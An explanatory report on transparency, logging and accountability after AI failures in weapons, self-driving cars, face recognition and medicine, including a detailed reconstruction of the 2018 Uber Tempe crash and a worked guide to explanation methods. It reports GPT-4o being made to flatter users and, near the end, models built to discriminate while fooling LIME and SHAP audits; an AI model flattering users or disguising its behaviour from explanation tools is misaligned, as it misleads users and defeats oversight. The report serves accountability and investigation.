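# Transparency and accountability when AI systems fail in weapons, vehicles, face recognition and medicine

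## What must be known after an AI system causes harm

Artificial intelligence now helps aim weapons, drive cars, pick suspects out of photographs and set doses of medicine, and each use has its own typical failure. A weapon hits something nobody meant to hit, such as a school. A car does not brake for someone crossing the road. A face recognition search gives a detective an innocent person's name. A dosing program recommends too much of a drug, or the wrong drug.

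After an AI system causes harm, someone has to work out what happened, who must answer for it and how to prevent a repeat. This depends on transparency, which means that the people who need to know how the system was built, what it did and why can find out. It also depends on accountability, which is an obligation to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a narrower, legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. An insurer can resolve it by settling a claim, without anyone explaining what happened or why.

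A malfunction is harmful or wrong behaviour by a system in use, whether a part broke or the system worked as designed but the design was wrong. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has a broader definition of an AI incident, which includes harm that comes directly or indirectly from a system's development or use as well as from its malfunction (quoted in Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025).

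### The decision chain

The decision chain is the sequence of steps from input data to the action that caused harm. A model turns the data into an output, software rules act on the output, and a person approves or overrules it. Then a weapon fires, a vehicle moves or a patient receives an injection. A fault can occur at any step.

The cause of the harm may be in the data. In February 2026, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. According to officials whose account Chennamkulath summarises in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), the site had changed years earlier, but the military had not updated its targeting database to show this. Even a flawless model working from that record could have produced the wrong target.

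The cause of the harm may be in the trained model. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users. The company's best guess was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined badly. The cause may also be in something a person wrote by hand. In May 2025, somebody at xAI edited the Grok chatbot's standing instructions, and according to the company, the edit made Grok raise a political claim about South Africa in unrelated conversations.

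Integration faults arise where the AI system connects to other equipment. A coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the software around the model does not pass on all the error messages. A hospital scale that sends a weight in pounds to a program that reads the number as kilograms would cause a similar fault, even though both work as designed.

Investigators also need to know what people did. A face recognition search returns a candidate list, a ranked set of similar faces, and each face on it is only a lead for a detective to check. Angela Lipps, who spent about six months in detention over bank thefts in a state she had never visited, alleges that police did not check properly, as ABC News reported in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). One reason people skip the checking is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's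 output and overlook evidence against it. But the operator's actions are rarely the full explanation. One scheme that aviation investigators use for human error has four levels: the organisation, the supervision, the conditions in which the pilot was working and, last, the pilot's own act.

A system can also cause harm when every part works as designed. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car was designed not to use emergency braking to soften a collision, and that this was left to the human operator (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

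"Did the AI get it wrong?" is therefore a poor question to start from. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, objects to treating AI "as a discrete source of error". It argues that AI can amplify failures already present in how an armed force gathers and approves targets. If that is right, the decision to use a model there may be at fault even when the model made no error.

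### Why a model's reasons are not in its code

Suppose a dosing program contains the line "if the patient weighs less than 40 kilograms, halve the dose". An investigator can find that line, learn who wrote it and when, and determine exactly what it did during the incident.

Nobody writes the corresponding line in a trained model. Engineers choose a form of calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. They supply a large set of examples with known answers, and an automatic procedure nudges the weights until the outputs come close to those answers. A very small model might be a single sum:

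score = w₁ × age + w₂ × blood pressure + w₃ × kidney function

Anyone can see from the three weights which factor raised a patient's score. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, call a model interpretable when its structure shows in this way how it reaches a result. A modern network stacks millions or billions of weighted sums in layers and applies a nonlinear function to the results between layers, so the effect of any one weight depends on a great many others. The code only specifies the arithmetic, so much the same code could run a network that reads X-rays and one that reads number plates. The two networks would differ in their weights, which are very long lists of numbers.

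Lim and colleagues borrow Burrell's distinction between three sources of opacity: the owner conceals how the system works, understanding it takes specialist skill, or its mathematics does not match the way people reason. A court order can deal with concealment and an expert witness with the lack of skill, but neither can translate a billion weights into a reason that people would understand.

### Four things called transparency

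A regulator, a bereaved family and a software engineer may all demand transparency and want quite different things.

Some want documents that describe the system's training data, its test results and the uses its maker warned against. Others want the event log, a time-stamped record of the system's inputs, outputs, settings, software version and human interventions. Ezell and colleagues list documentation and activity logs separately among the things an investigator needs. The difference matters in practice because a maker can still write documentation after an accident, but a log has to be running when the accident happens.

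A doctor facing a surprising diagnosis is more likely to want an explanation of that single output. Explanation methods identify which inputs or internal steps led a model to an output, for example by highlighting the areas of a scan that affected it most. Many work from outside the model, using a second, simpler calculation that imitates it in similar cases. An explanation is only as useful as it is faithful, meaning how closely it matches what actually produced the output. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) stress that explanations added after the fact only approximate the model. They also separate explanation from justification. A physician can know why a program flagged a scan as high risk without knowing whether the flag was a good judgement, and one who disagrees with it may get little help from a highlighted patch.

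Institutional openness, which has little to do with software, concerns whether a police force admits that it ran a face search or whether a ministry publishes its inquiry's findings. By late September 2026 the Pentagon had not released its full investigation of the Minab strike, so parts of the public account rested on what officials told reporters, as Chennamkulath notes.

Any of these can exist without the others. An army may keep an excellent log but classify it, and a carmaker may publish a long safety manual for a car that records almost nothing.

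### What makes someone accountable

Even complete openness can leave nobody answerable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a superior or even a journalist. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

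Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, since without it the actor is only providing information. The consequences need not be punishments or come from the forum itself. An ombudsman often cannot impose a penalty but still obtains redress, and an audit office exposes waste but leaves parliament to press the minister. Publishing information does not amount to accountability either, because no particular body has to examine it.

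Bovens was writing about European Union officials, but his definition applies easily to companies. A carmaker that posts its crash data online is being transparent, but it is accountable once a regulator can ask why braking distances grew after an update and order the cars off the road if the answer is bad. "Accountable" is also used as praise, and in *Two Concepts of Accountability* Bovens separates accountability as a mechanism from this other sense, accountability as a virtue, which a company can advertise without answering to any forum.

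On this account, a machine is poorly suited to be the actor. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Accountability*, a university teaching case, quotes the anthropologist Webb Keane's suggestion that an accountable machine must be able to respond when someone asks it "why?". Such a response would provide an explanation at most. A program loses nothing when a court rules against it, so the forum has to look for people or organisations behind it. Sometimes a machine causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

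### Facts for repair and facts for blame

*An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen's description of accountability, which includes both finding causes and assigning responsibility. These two tasks require different evidence, as an invented case shows.

A delivery van with automatic braking brakes too late and hits a cyclist. The van's log shows the cyclist 46 metres ahead at a moment when footage from a shop camera shows a gap of 30. Two weeks earlier, a garage had replaced the windscreen and refitted the van's camera one degree out of line. The software calculates distance from the angle at which the camera sees a wheel meet the road. For a camera 1.5 metres up, an error of one degree is enough to turn 30 metres into 46. The software did not check the camera's angle when the van started.

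An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs to know about the tilt and the missing check, and how many other vans have new windscreens. The remedy might be a recall, in which the manufacturer formally corrects a safety defect. For software, this may be an update sent to every vehicle.

None of that settles who is to blame, which depends on who knew about the danger, who had control and what they owed to other road users. Investigators would need to find out whether the manufacturer had seen earlier reports of tilted cameras, whether the garage had the calibration instructions, and whether the fleet manager demanded the van back before the mechanic could follow them. If an email proved that the manufacturer had known about the danger for a year, the blame would shift heavily towards it, but the repair would be the same. If it also turned out that the garage had done its work properly and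 a weak bracket had let the camera slip, the repair would have to include a new bracket, but the manufacturer would be no less to blame for its year of silence.

For transport accidents, American law separates the inquiry into prevention from the inquiry into blame. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign fault, and a statute bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. Ezell and colleagues take a similar approach to AI agents. When a cause could count as part of either the system or its surroundings, they advise classifying it wherever that best helps to find a correction. This is sensible for engineers, but a court could hardly assign blame that way.

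### Tested reliability against explanation

Many people doubt that knowing why a system produced an output is very useful. They think the public instead needs proof that the system works.

The philosopher Alex John London argues that choosing a readable model over an opaque one that detects disease better puts patients at risk. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and that they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood, yet patients benefited from both drugs. In a passage that Hatherley and colleagues quote and dispute, he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of some benefit to offset the risk. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this position reliabilism and discusses it alongside two other responses to opaque medical models, explaining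 them after the fact and building interpretable models from the start.

Nicolas Economou, who runs a legal software company, compared AI systems with cars in *Intelligent to a Fault*, a Scientific American interview. He said that someone who watched a car being built from start to finish would know no more about how safe it is on the road. Buyers instead trust the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes cars and publishes ratings.

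This argument is mostly right about the decision whether to adopt a system. Lim and colleagues, who see value in transparent models, grant that one can test reliability and fairness by comparing enough outputs with existing data, without looking inside the model. Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy in tests does not guarantee healthier patients, because doctors have to act on the output and may reject or misread what they cannot interpret. That worry is fair, but a trial that measured patients' health as well as the model's accuracy would largely answer it.

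After an accident, investigators need to know why the system failed in that case, and a failure rate of one in 10,000 doesn't explain this. The rate is also a weak guide to whether a repair has fixed the cause. If a fault strikes at random once in 10,000 uses and the repair does nothing, a test on 1,000 ordinary cases still has about a 90 per cent chance of showing no failures (0.9999^1,000). Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. An engineer who knows the cause can test the repair more quickly, for example by tilting the van's camera by a degree and seeing whether the new check detects it. Crash ratings have the same limit, since they don't explain why a particular car's brakes failed.

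This reply supports investigation more than explanation methods. A log, a shop camera and a garage's work revealed the cause of the van crash, and nobody had to interpret the network's weights. London's argument therefore still holds against a general demand that every model be explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, similarly finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. Cases are harder when the fault does lie in the weights, because an engineer has few other sources of evidence and an unfaithful explanation can lead them to fix the wrong thing.

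## Recording and reconstructing events in a self-driving car crash

A self-driving car produces a huge number of intermediate results every second but stores few of them. Engineers choose which to store long before any crash, and their choice limits what investigators can establish afterwards.

### What a recorder has to keep

Driving software repeats the same steps many times a second. It takes in readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), groups the readings into objects, and gives each object a class such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian". It then predicts each object's path, chooses a path for the car, and sends commands to the steering and brakes.

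A recorder needs to save the result of every step, because a mistake at any of them can cause the same late braking. If the log contains no object where a person was standing, the fault is probably in the sensors or in detection. If the object is there but has the wrong class, engineers should check the classifier. If the class is correct but the predicted path is wrong, that suggests a fault in the prediction step. And if the predicted path is correct but the car did not brake, the cause is probably the rules for choosing an action or the brakes themselves.

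The log should also include alerts and the driver's use of the wheel, pedals and screen. The logged settings show which safety functions were off. The software version should be recorded because a company can update its cars within days of a crash, and engineers need the version that was running at the time to rerun the event.

All these entries need time stamps from one clock. If the braking computer's clock runs half a second behind the warning system's, a driver who brakes 0.3 seconds after an alert will appear to have braked 0.2 seconds before it, and the alert will look useless.

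### Ordinary crash recorders and recorders for automated driving

Many ordinary cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. This suits a car with a human driver because investigators can ask the driver about the rest. The UN rules for these recorders, as published on EUR-Lex, do not cover the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, or the date and time of the event. This protects privacy, but investigators therefore cannot match the crash to a phone call using the required data alone.

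UN rules provide for a separate recorder in automated vehicles, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). According to a UN framework document that Doherty (2021) quotes, data from vehicle recorders should establish the cause of any crash and the status of both the driving system and the driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways, requires much less. Its recorder makes an entry when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision, and stamps each entry with the date and the time to the second. These entries are enough to show whether the person or the system was driving, but not why the system drove into something, because the regulation does not require a record of detected objects or predicted paths.

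SAE International's engineering standard *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) specifies a minimum set of data and a common format to supplement the ordinary recorder, because without a human driver, the driving system may be the only source of information about a collision. A standard from IEEE (2023) defines the data for automation Levels 3 to 5, at which the system does all the driving while it is engaged. Manufacturers do not have to follow these standards unless a law adopts them.

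The UN is also working on fuller requirements. Its forum for vehicle rules endorsed guidance on DSSAD in June 2025, according to *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of vehicle regulations. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes the UK government's part in choosing the data, which should serve incident investigation as well as routine monitoring. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs shows that by 2026 the working group had moved the guidance into annexes of the new UN rules on automated driving, with two items still open. Sweden's representative asked whether Regulation 157 would change to match. If it does not, cars approved under it may continue to record less data.

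### Logging under the EU AI Act

Three articles of the EU AI Act concern the logs of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a police search for a face from CCTV footage. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result.

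Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Six months is short for a legal dispute. Angela Lipps spent about that long in detention in the United States. If someone were held for six months after a wrong face recognition match, the police might be allowed to delete the log by the time that person was released.

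None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The amendments did not change the wording of the three articles, but the Commission may limit Articles 12 and 19 for products whose own safety law gives equal protection.

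Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, and so are new copies of the same model. A private hospital could therefore buy a dosing program in 2031 that does not meet Article 12, if the maker sold the first copy before August 2028 and has not significantly changed the design since. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

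Cars fall largely outside this scheme. The *EU AI Act* applies only a few of its articles to motor vehicles, and Articles 12, 19 and 26 are not among them. Article 109 instead requires the Commission to take Chapter III, Section 2 into account when it writes vehicle safety rules. That section includes Article 12 but not the duties to store logs. The Act therefore pushes vehicle rules towards logging but does not require anyone to keep a car's log for six months. By contrast, the 2026 amendments expressly carry over Article 19 for machinery. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it does not require logs for weapons.

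### Storage, privacy and control of the data

Keeping everything a self-driving car records is expensive. Eleven high-definition cameras, each recording 30 uncompressed colour frames a second, would produce about two gigabytes a second, or more than seven terabytes an hour. A list of 100 detected objects, with 100 bytes for each, updated ten times a second, would take up 360 megabytes an hour. Compressing the images narrows the gap, but a company can still afford to keep the object lists for far longer.

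One compromise is to save the raw data only around a trigger, such as hard braking. The choice of trigger needs care, because a car that misjudges a pedestrian may not brake hard, and hitting a person barely slows a heavy vehicle. The NTSB found that the car in the Tempe crash hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph and was still doing 37 mph 0.7 seconds later. Its airbag module registered a sudden deceleration only when the car lost 7 mph within a second.

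Investigators' need for data conflicts with privacy. European Union rules for ordinary recorders require manufacturers to protect the data from manipulation, provide access to it through a standard interface and make it possible to anonymise it. A camera pointed at the driver is much more intrusive than a speed record, but in the Tempe crash such a camera supplied some of the most important evidence.

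The manufacturer usually designs the recorder, owns the tools for decoding it and may hold the only full copy of the data. Investigators then depend on the company whose product they are examining, a problem that arose with Tesla's crash data in the Benavides lawsuit and with Cruise's report of a crash to regulators. The manufacturer's control could grow if the data leave the car, which the co-chair of the UN's recorder group thought possible in future, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. Another session report on the site records that officials accepted the use of DSSAD data in liability cases but did not regard it as the primary goal of the UN rules.

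### The Tempe crash second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, where her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It also had a separate fleet-monitoring system with a camera that faced Vasquez.

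To predict an object's path, Uber's software combined its earlier positions with a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would probably continue along it. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions. It gave no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

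Uber had also built in a one-second delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up too abruptly, the software waited for that second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually.

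Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies told investigators that the radars might interfere with each other and that the brake module could not prioritize between two sets of commands.

The table combines the car's log with the video of Vasquez. It also shows when Volvo's systems would have acted, according to a simulation that Volvo ran for the investigation.

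| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's class for Herzberg and predicted path | Operator, warnings and brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trip | – | – | Volvo's warning and emergency braking off |
| About 6 | 44 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle; no path predicted | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other; stationary; no history | No response |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle; stationary; history lost | No response |
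| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle; moving along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other; history lost each time | No response |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle; stationary; history lost | No response |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle; moving along the next lane | Volvo's warning would have sounded |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other; stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
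| 1.4 | – | – | Volvo's emergency braking would have begun |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle; in the car's path | Steering around her no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | – | – | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle; in the car's path | Delay ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| Impact | 39 | – | – |
| 0.7 after | 37 | – | Vasquez brakes |

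### What each record showed

The object log showed that the car detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, which ruled out the simplest explanation, a failure to detect her. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her classification, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road.

In the last 3.9 seconds before impact, the car slowed from 44.8 to 39 mph. The record of planned actions showed that the software had planned to slow down for a right turn at the next junction. Without that record, the slowing could be mistaken for an attempt to brake for Herzberg.

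If the car had logged only its final actions, investigators would have seen a gentle loss of speed, a turn of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braking 0.7 seconds after it. They might reasonably have concluded that a woman had stepped out of the dark in front of a driver who reacted late. They would not have known that the system kept changing its classification of her, discarded her earlier positions and delayed its response by design. A fault log would not have helped either, because the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

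The delay probably mattered less than the lost positions. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. If the software had started braking then, within its limits on braking force and on how quickly that force could build up, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its class changed and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks. In that simulation, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit her.

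The settings also raised the possibility that the car Volvo sold would have done better than the car Uber modified. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, and a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

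The video of Vasquez showed that she looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same street, during the first lap of the route. Vasquez told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which operators report unusual events, but the tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

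Police obtained records from streaming services, which showed a television programme playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., throughout the trip. The records do not show whether she was watching it, and the camera could not see the phone. Her lawyers later said that the phone playing the programme was on the passenger seat and that she had been looking at a work messaging app on a company phone on her knee (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, 2023), so on either account she was not watching the road.

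The forward-facing video made the street look considerably darker than it was to the eye. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, which misleadingly suggests that even an attentive driver would have struggled to stop. Four nights later, police drove the same Volvo towards an officer in dark clothes who was holding a bicycle, and the driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. That driver was doing 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test overstates how far away a driver would have noticed Herzberg. The investigators also considered the bend before the crash site and where drivers normally look, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

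The Volvo's factory modules held only 8 to 15 seconds of data, but they provided an independent check on Uber's figures for the car's motion, and the two agreed. The modules could not confirm how Uber's system had classified objects or predicted their paths. For that, investigators relied on data and a playback that Uber supplied.

Even this unusually full record had gaps. A small communication delay left it unclear whether the gradual slowdown had started before Vasquez took the wheel. The log also recorded the classes the software chose but not why it chose them. The NTSB attributed the failure to recognise a pedestrian to a design that did not consider people crossing away from crosswalks, but that does not explain why the class kept switching between "vehicle" and "other". Uber could fix the path prediction without knowing the reason, because once the software kept an object's history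 through every change of class, an unstable label disrupted the prediction less.

### Probable cause and legal outcomes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber's self-driving division: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency (the decline in attention that comes from watching a machine that rarely fails). It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

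The evidence about Uber's management came from company documents and interviews, since event logs don't record it. The self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, and about five months before the crash it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It could check operators on video but rarely did, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. Uber had reason to expect trouble, because in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, and operators said they routinely encountered people crossing the road outside crosswalks. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

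Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon afterwards (Meyer, 2019). The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the charging decision to a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not give her reasons (Polk, 2019). She added that the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

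The case against Vasquez took much longer. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR reported that her lawyer told the court Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone, while the prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only". People often cite the outcome as an example of blame falling on the nearest operator. Because Uber settled and Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury heard the evidence about Uber's design choices.

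### Securing evidence in the first hours

Some evidence disappears quickly, and the company's engineers may want to start repairs straight away. Once the injured have help and the scene is safe, investigators should take these steps, roughly in this order:

- Do not drive, restart or update the car. Disconnect it from the network, and find out what is in its temporary memory before cutting the power.
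- Send the manufacturer and the operating company a written demand to preserve everything from before the trip began, including raw sensor data, object lists, planned paths, alerts, video, maps and copies held on remote servers. In Tempe, Uber's data went back to the preparations in the garage.
- Write down the software version and the settings, especially any safety functions that were off. Ask the company to keep a working copy of that version so that engineers can rerun the crash. Other cars with the same version may share the fault, as Waymo's robotaxis did when they passed stopped school buses.
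- Compare every clock with one reference time, including those in the car, the phones and any nearby security cameras, and note the differences.
- Copy the factory crash recorder separately from the automated-driving log. It may be the only check on the company's data.
- Secure all phones in the car, both personal and company ones, with legal authority where the law requires it. Note where each one was, and ask phone and streaming companies to preserve their records.
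- Decide at once whether to test the operator for alcohol and drugs. Nobody tested Vasquez, although Uber's own policy required it. Investigators had to rely on a police officer's assessment at the scene.
- Take the operator's account before the operator sees the logs, and compare it with them afterwards.
- Collect footage from shops, homes and passing cars before it is overwritten.
- Photograph the road, signs and street lights, and return at the same hour to check what a driver could see. The city later replaced the brick path on the median in Tempe with rocks, so a later visit would have found a different scene.
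- Keep the original files untouched and work on copies. Compute a digital fingerprint of each file, which will reveal any later change, and record who has handled it.

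## Finding out why a model produced a wrong output

Investigators could not tell from the log of the Tempe crash why Uber's software kept reclassifying Herzberg. When the fault may lie inside a trained model, investigators have to experiment by changing something, running the model again and seeing what happens to the output. Most explanation methods organise such experiments or summarise their results, and some are much more trustworthy than others.

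### From one wrong output to a tested cause

A hypothetical hospital program recommends 200 mg of a drug for a patient who should get 100 mg. Her kidney function is 50 millilitres a minute and she weighs 50 kilograms. A scanner that turns faxed forms into text misread two faint fives, so the program received a kidney function of 80 and a weight of 60. Healthy kidneys remove the drug faster, so a higher kidney function leads to a higher dose. When the inquiry starts, nobody at the hospital knows about the scanner.

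Investigators begin by reproducing the output. They need the version of the model that was running, its settings and the exact input it received, which in a medical case may differ from the patient's chart. If the rerun gives a different output, the log is incomplete or the version is wrong, and explaining the rerun would not explain the incident. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so investigators have to run it many times and report how often the wrong answer comes up.

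Investigators then change one input at a time and keep the rest fixed. Comparing the inputs with the chart shows that two values are wrong, so four runs cover every combination of original and corrected values.

| Kidney value | Weight | Recommended dose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 mg |
| Misread | Correct | 160 mg |
| Correct | Misread | 120 mg |
| Misread | Misread | 200 mg |

The kidney error alone adds 60 mg to the dose and the weight error alone adds 20 mg, but together they add 100 mg. The extra 20 mg appears only when both values are wrong, so investigators have to test suspicious inputs together as well as one at a time.

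Investigators can't identify the cause from one patient's case, because the scanner, one ward's forms or a clerk's typing might be at fault, so they search the records for similar failures. Suppose they find wrong values on faxed forms but none on forms that staff typed in directly, and the correct value contained a five in every case. This pattern suggests the hypothesis that the scanner misreads faint fives.

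To test the hypothesis, they print new forms, some faint and some dark, some with fives and some without, and write down in advance which ones they expect the scanner to misread. The forms have to be new because the hypothesis already fits the cases that suggested it. They also have to include some that the scanner is expected to read correctly, or a scanner that misread everything would seem to confirm the hypothesis.

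*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who explain neural networks need similar discipline. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches. The paper collects reports of explanation methods that give plausible findings about networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and testing each finding against specific rival explanations, both of which an investigator with access to the model's weights can also do.

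### Counterfactual explanations

*When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) defines a counterfactual explanation as one that gives the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different outcome. If the patient can safely take at most 130 mg, correcting the kidney value is enough to bring the dose within the limit because it lowers the dose to 120 mg, while correcting only the weight leaves it at 160 mg.

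This is good evidence because anyone with the same version of the program can check it by running it. But to find the "smallest" change, somebody has to decide how many kilograms count as much as ten millilitres a minute, and a different decision can produce a different explanation. The search may also suggest impossible changes, such as making the patient 20 years younger.

The cause is harder to identify when either error alone would have been enough to cause an overdose. Suppose the safe limit is 110 mg. Correcting only the kidney value leaves the dose at 120 mg, and correcting only the weight leaves it at 160 mg, both above the limit. Someone who tested only these single corrections might wrongly conclude that neither error was a cause. Only the full set of four runs shows that each was enough by itself.

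### Dividing an error between the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. The best-known rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For a model with d inputs, forming the set N, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their values from the incident and the rest have reference values. The second bracket is the change in output from adding input i to S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S change before i does, if the inputs change from reference values to incident values one at a time in random order.

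With two inputs there are only two orders. If the kidney value switches first, it adds 60 mg (from 100 to 160) and the weight then adds 40. If the weight switches first, it adds 20 and the kidney value then adds 80. The averages are:

- Kidney value: (60 + 80) / 2 = 70 mg
- Weight: (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 mg

The shares add up to the whole excess of 100 mg. Shapley proved that only his rule meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, inputs with identical effects must get equal shares, an input with no effect must get nothing, and an input's share in two combined games must equal the sum of its shares in the separate games.

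The number of combinations doubles with every input, so 20 inputs have more than a million. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, usually estimates the shares from a sample of combinations. LIME, the main alternative, makes many altered copies of the input and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for those copies.

The shares depend on the reference values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. A comparison with (0, 0) gives each input half the credit. A comparison with (1, 0), using a related method called integrated gradients, gives all the credit to the second input. Both results are correct because each measures the change from a different starting point. In the dosing case, the patient's true values are the natural reference, but a manufacturer's expert might prefer the values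 of the average patient on the ward and get different shares from the same program.

Preparing the data differently also changes the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a classifier fixed and sorted one input, age, into bands. In 45 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the test condition, the SHAP shares changed greatly while the predicted class stayed the same. LIME's shares changed less in relative terms but were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs of the same calculation. An inquiry that relies on such shares should therefore record how the data were prepared and run the calculation several times.

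Both methods also test the model on combinations of values that rarely occur together, where its outputs may mean little. According to Sarpong and Commey, Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so that LIME and SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations. Investigators should therefore be cautious when the company they are investigating supplies the explanation.

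### Why the shares describe the model and not the patient

The figures of 70 and 30 describe how one version of a program arrived at 200 mg. They would be the same if a nurse had spotted the error and thrown the syringe away. Whether the overdose injured the patient depends on the drug, her blood levels and the course of her illness, and the program has no data on most of these. The shares also do not show that 100 mg was the right dose, because the calculation took that medical judgement as its reference.

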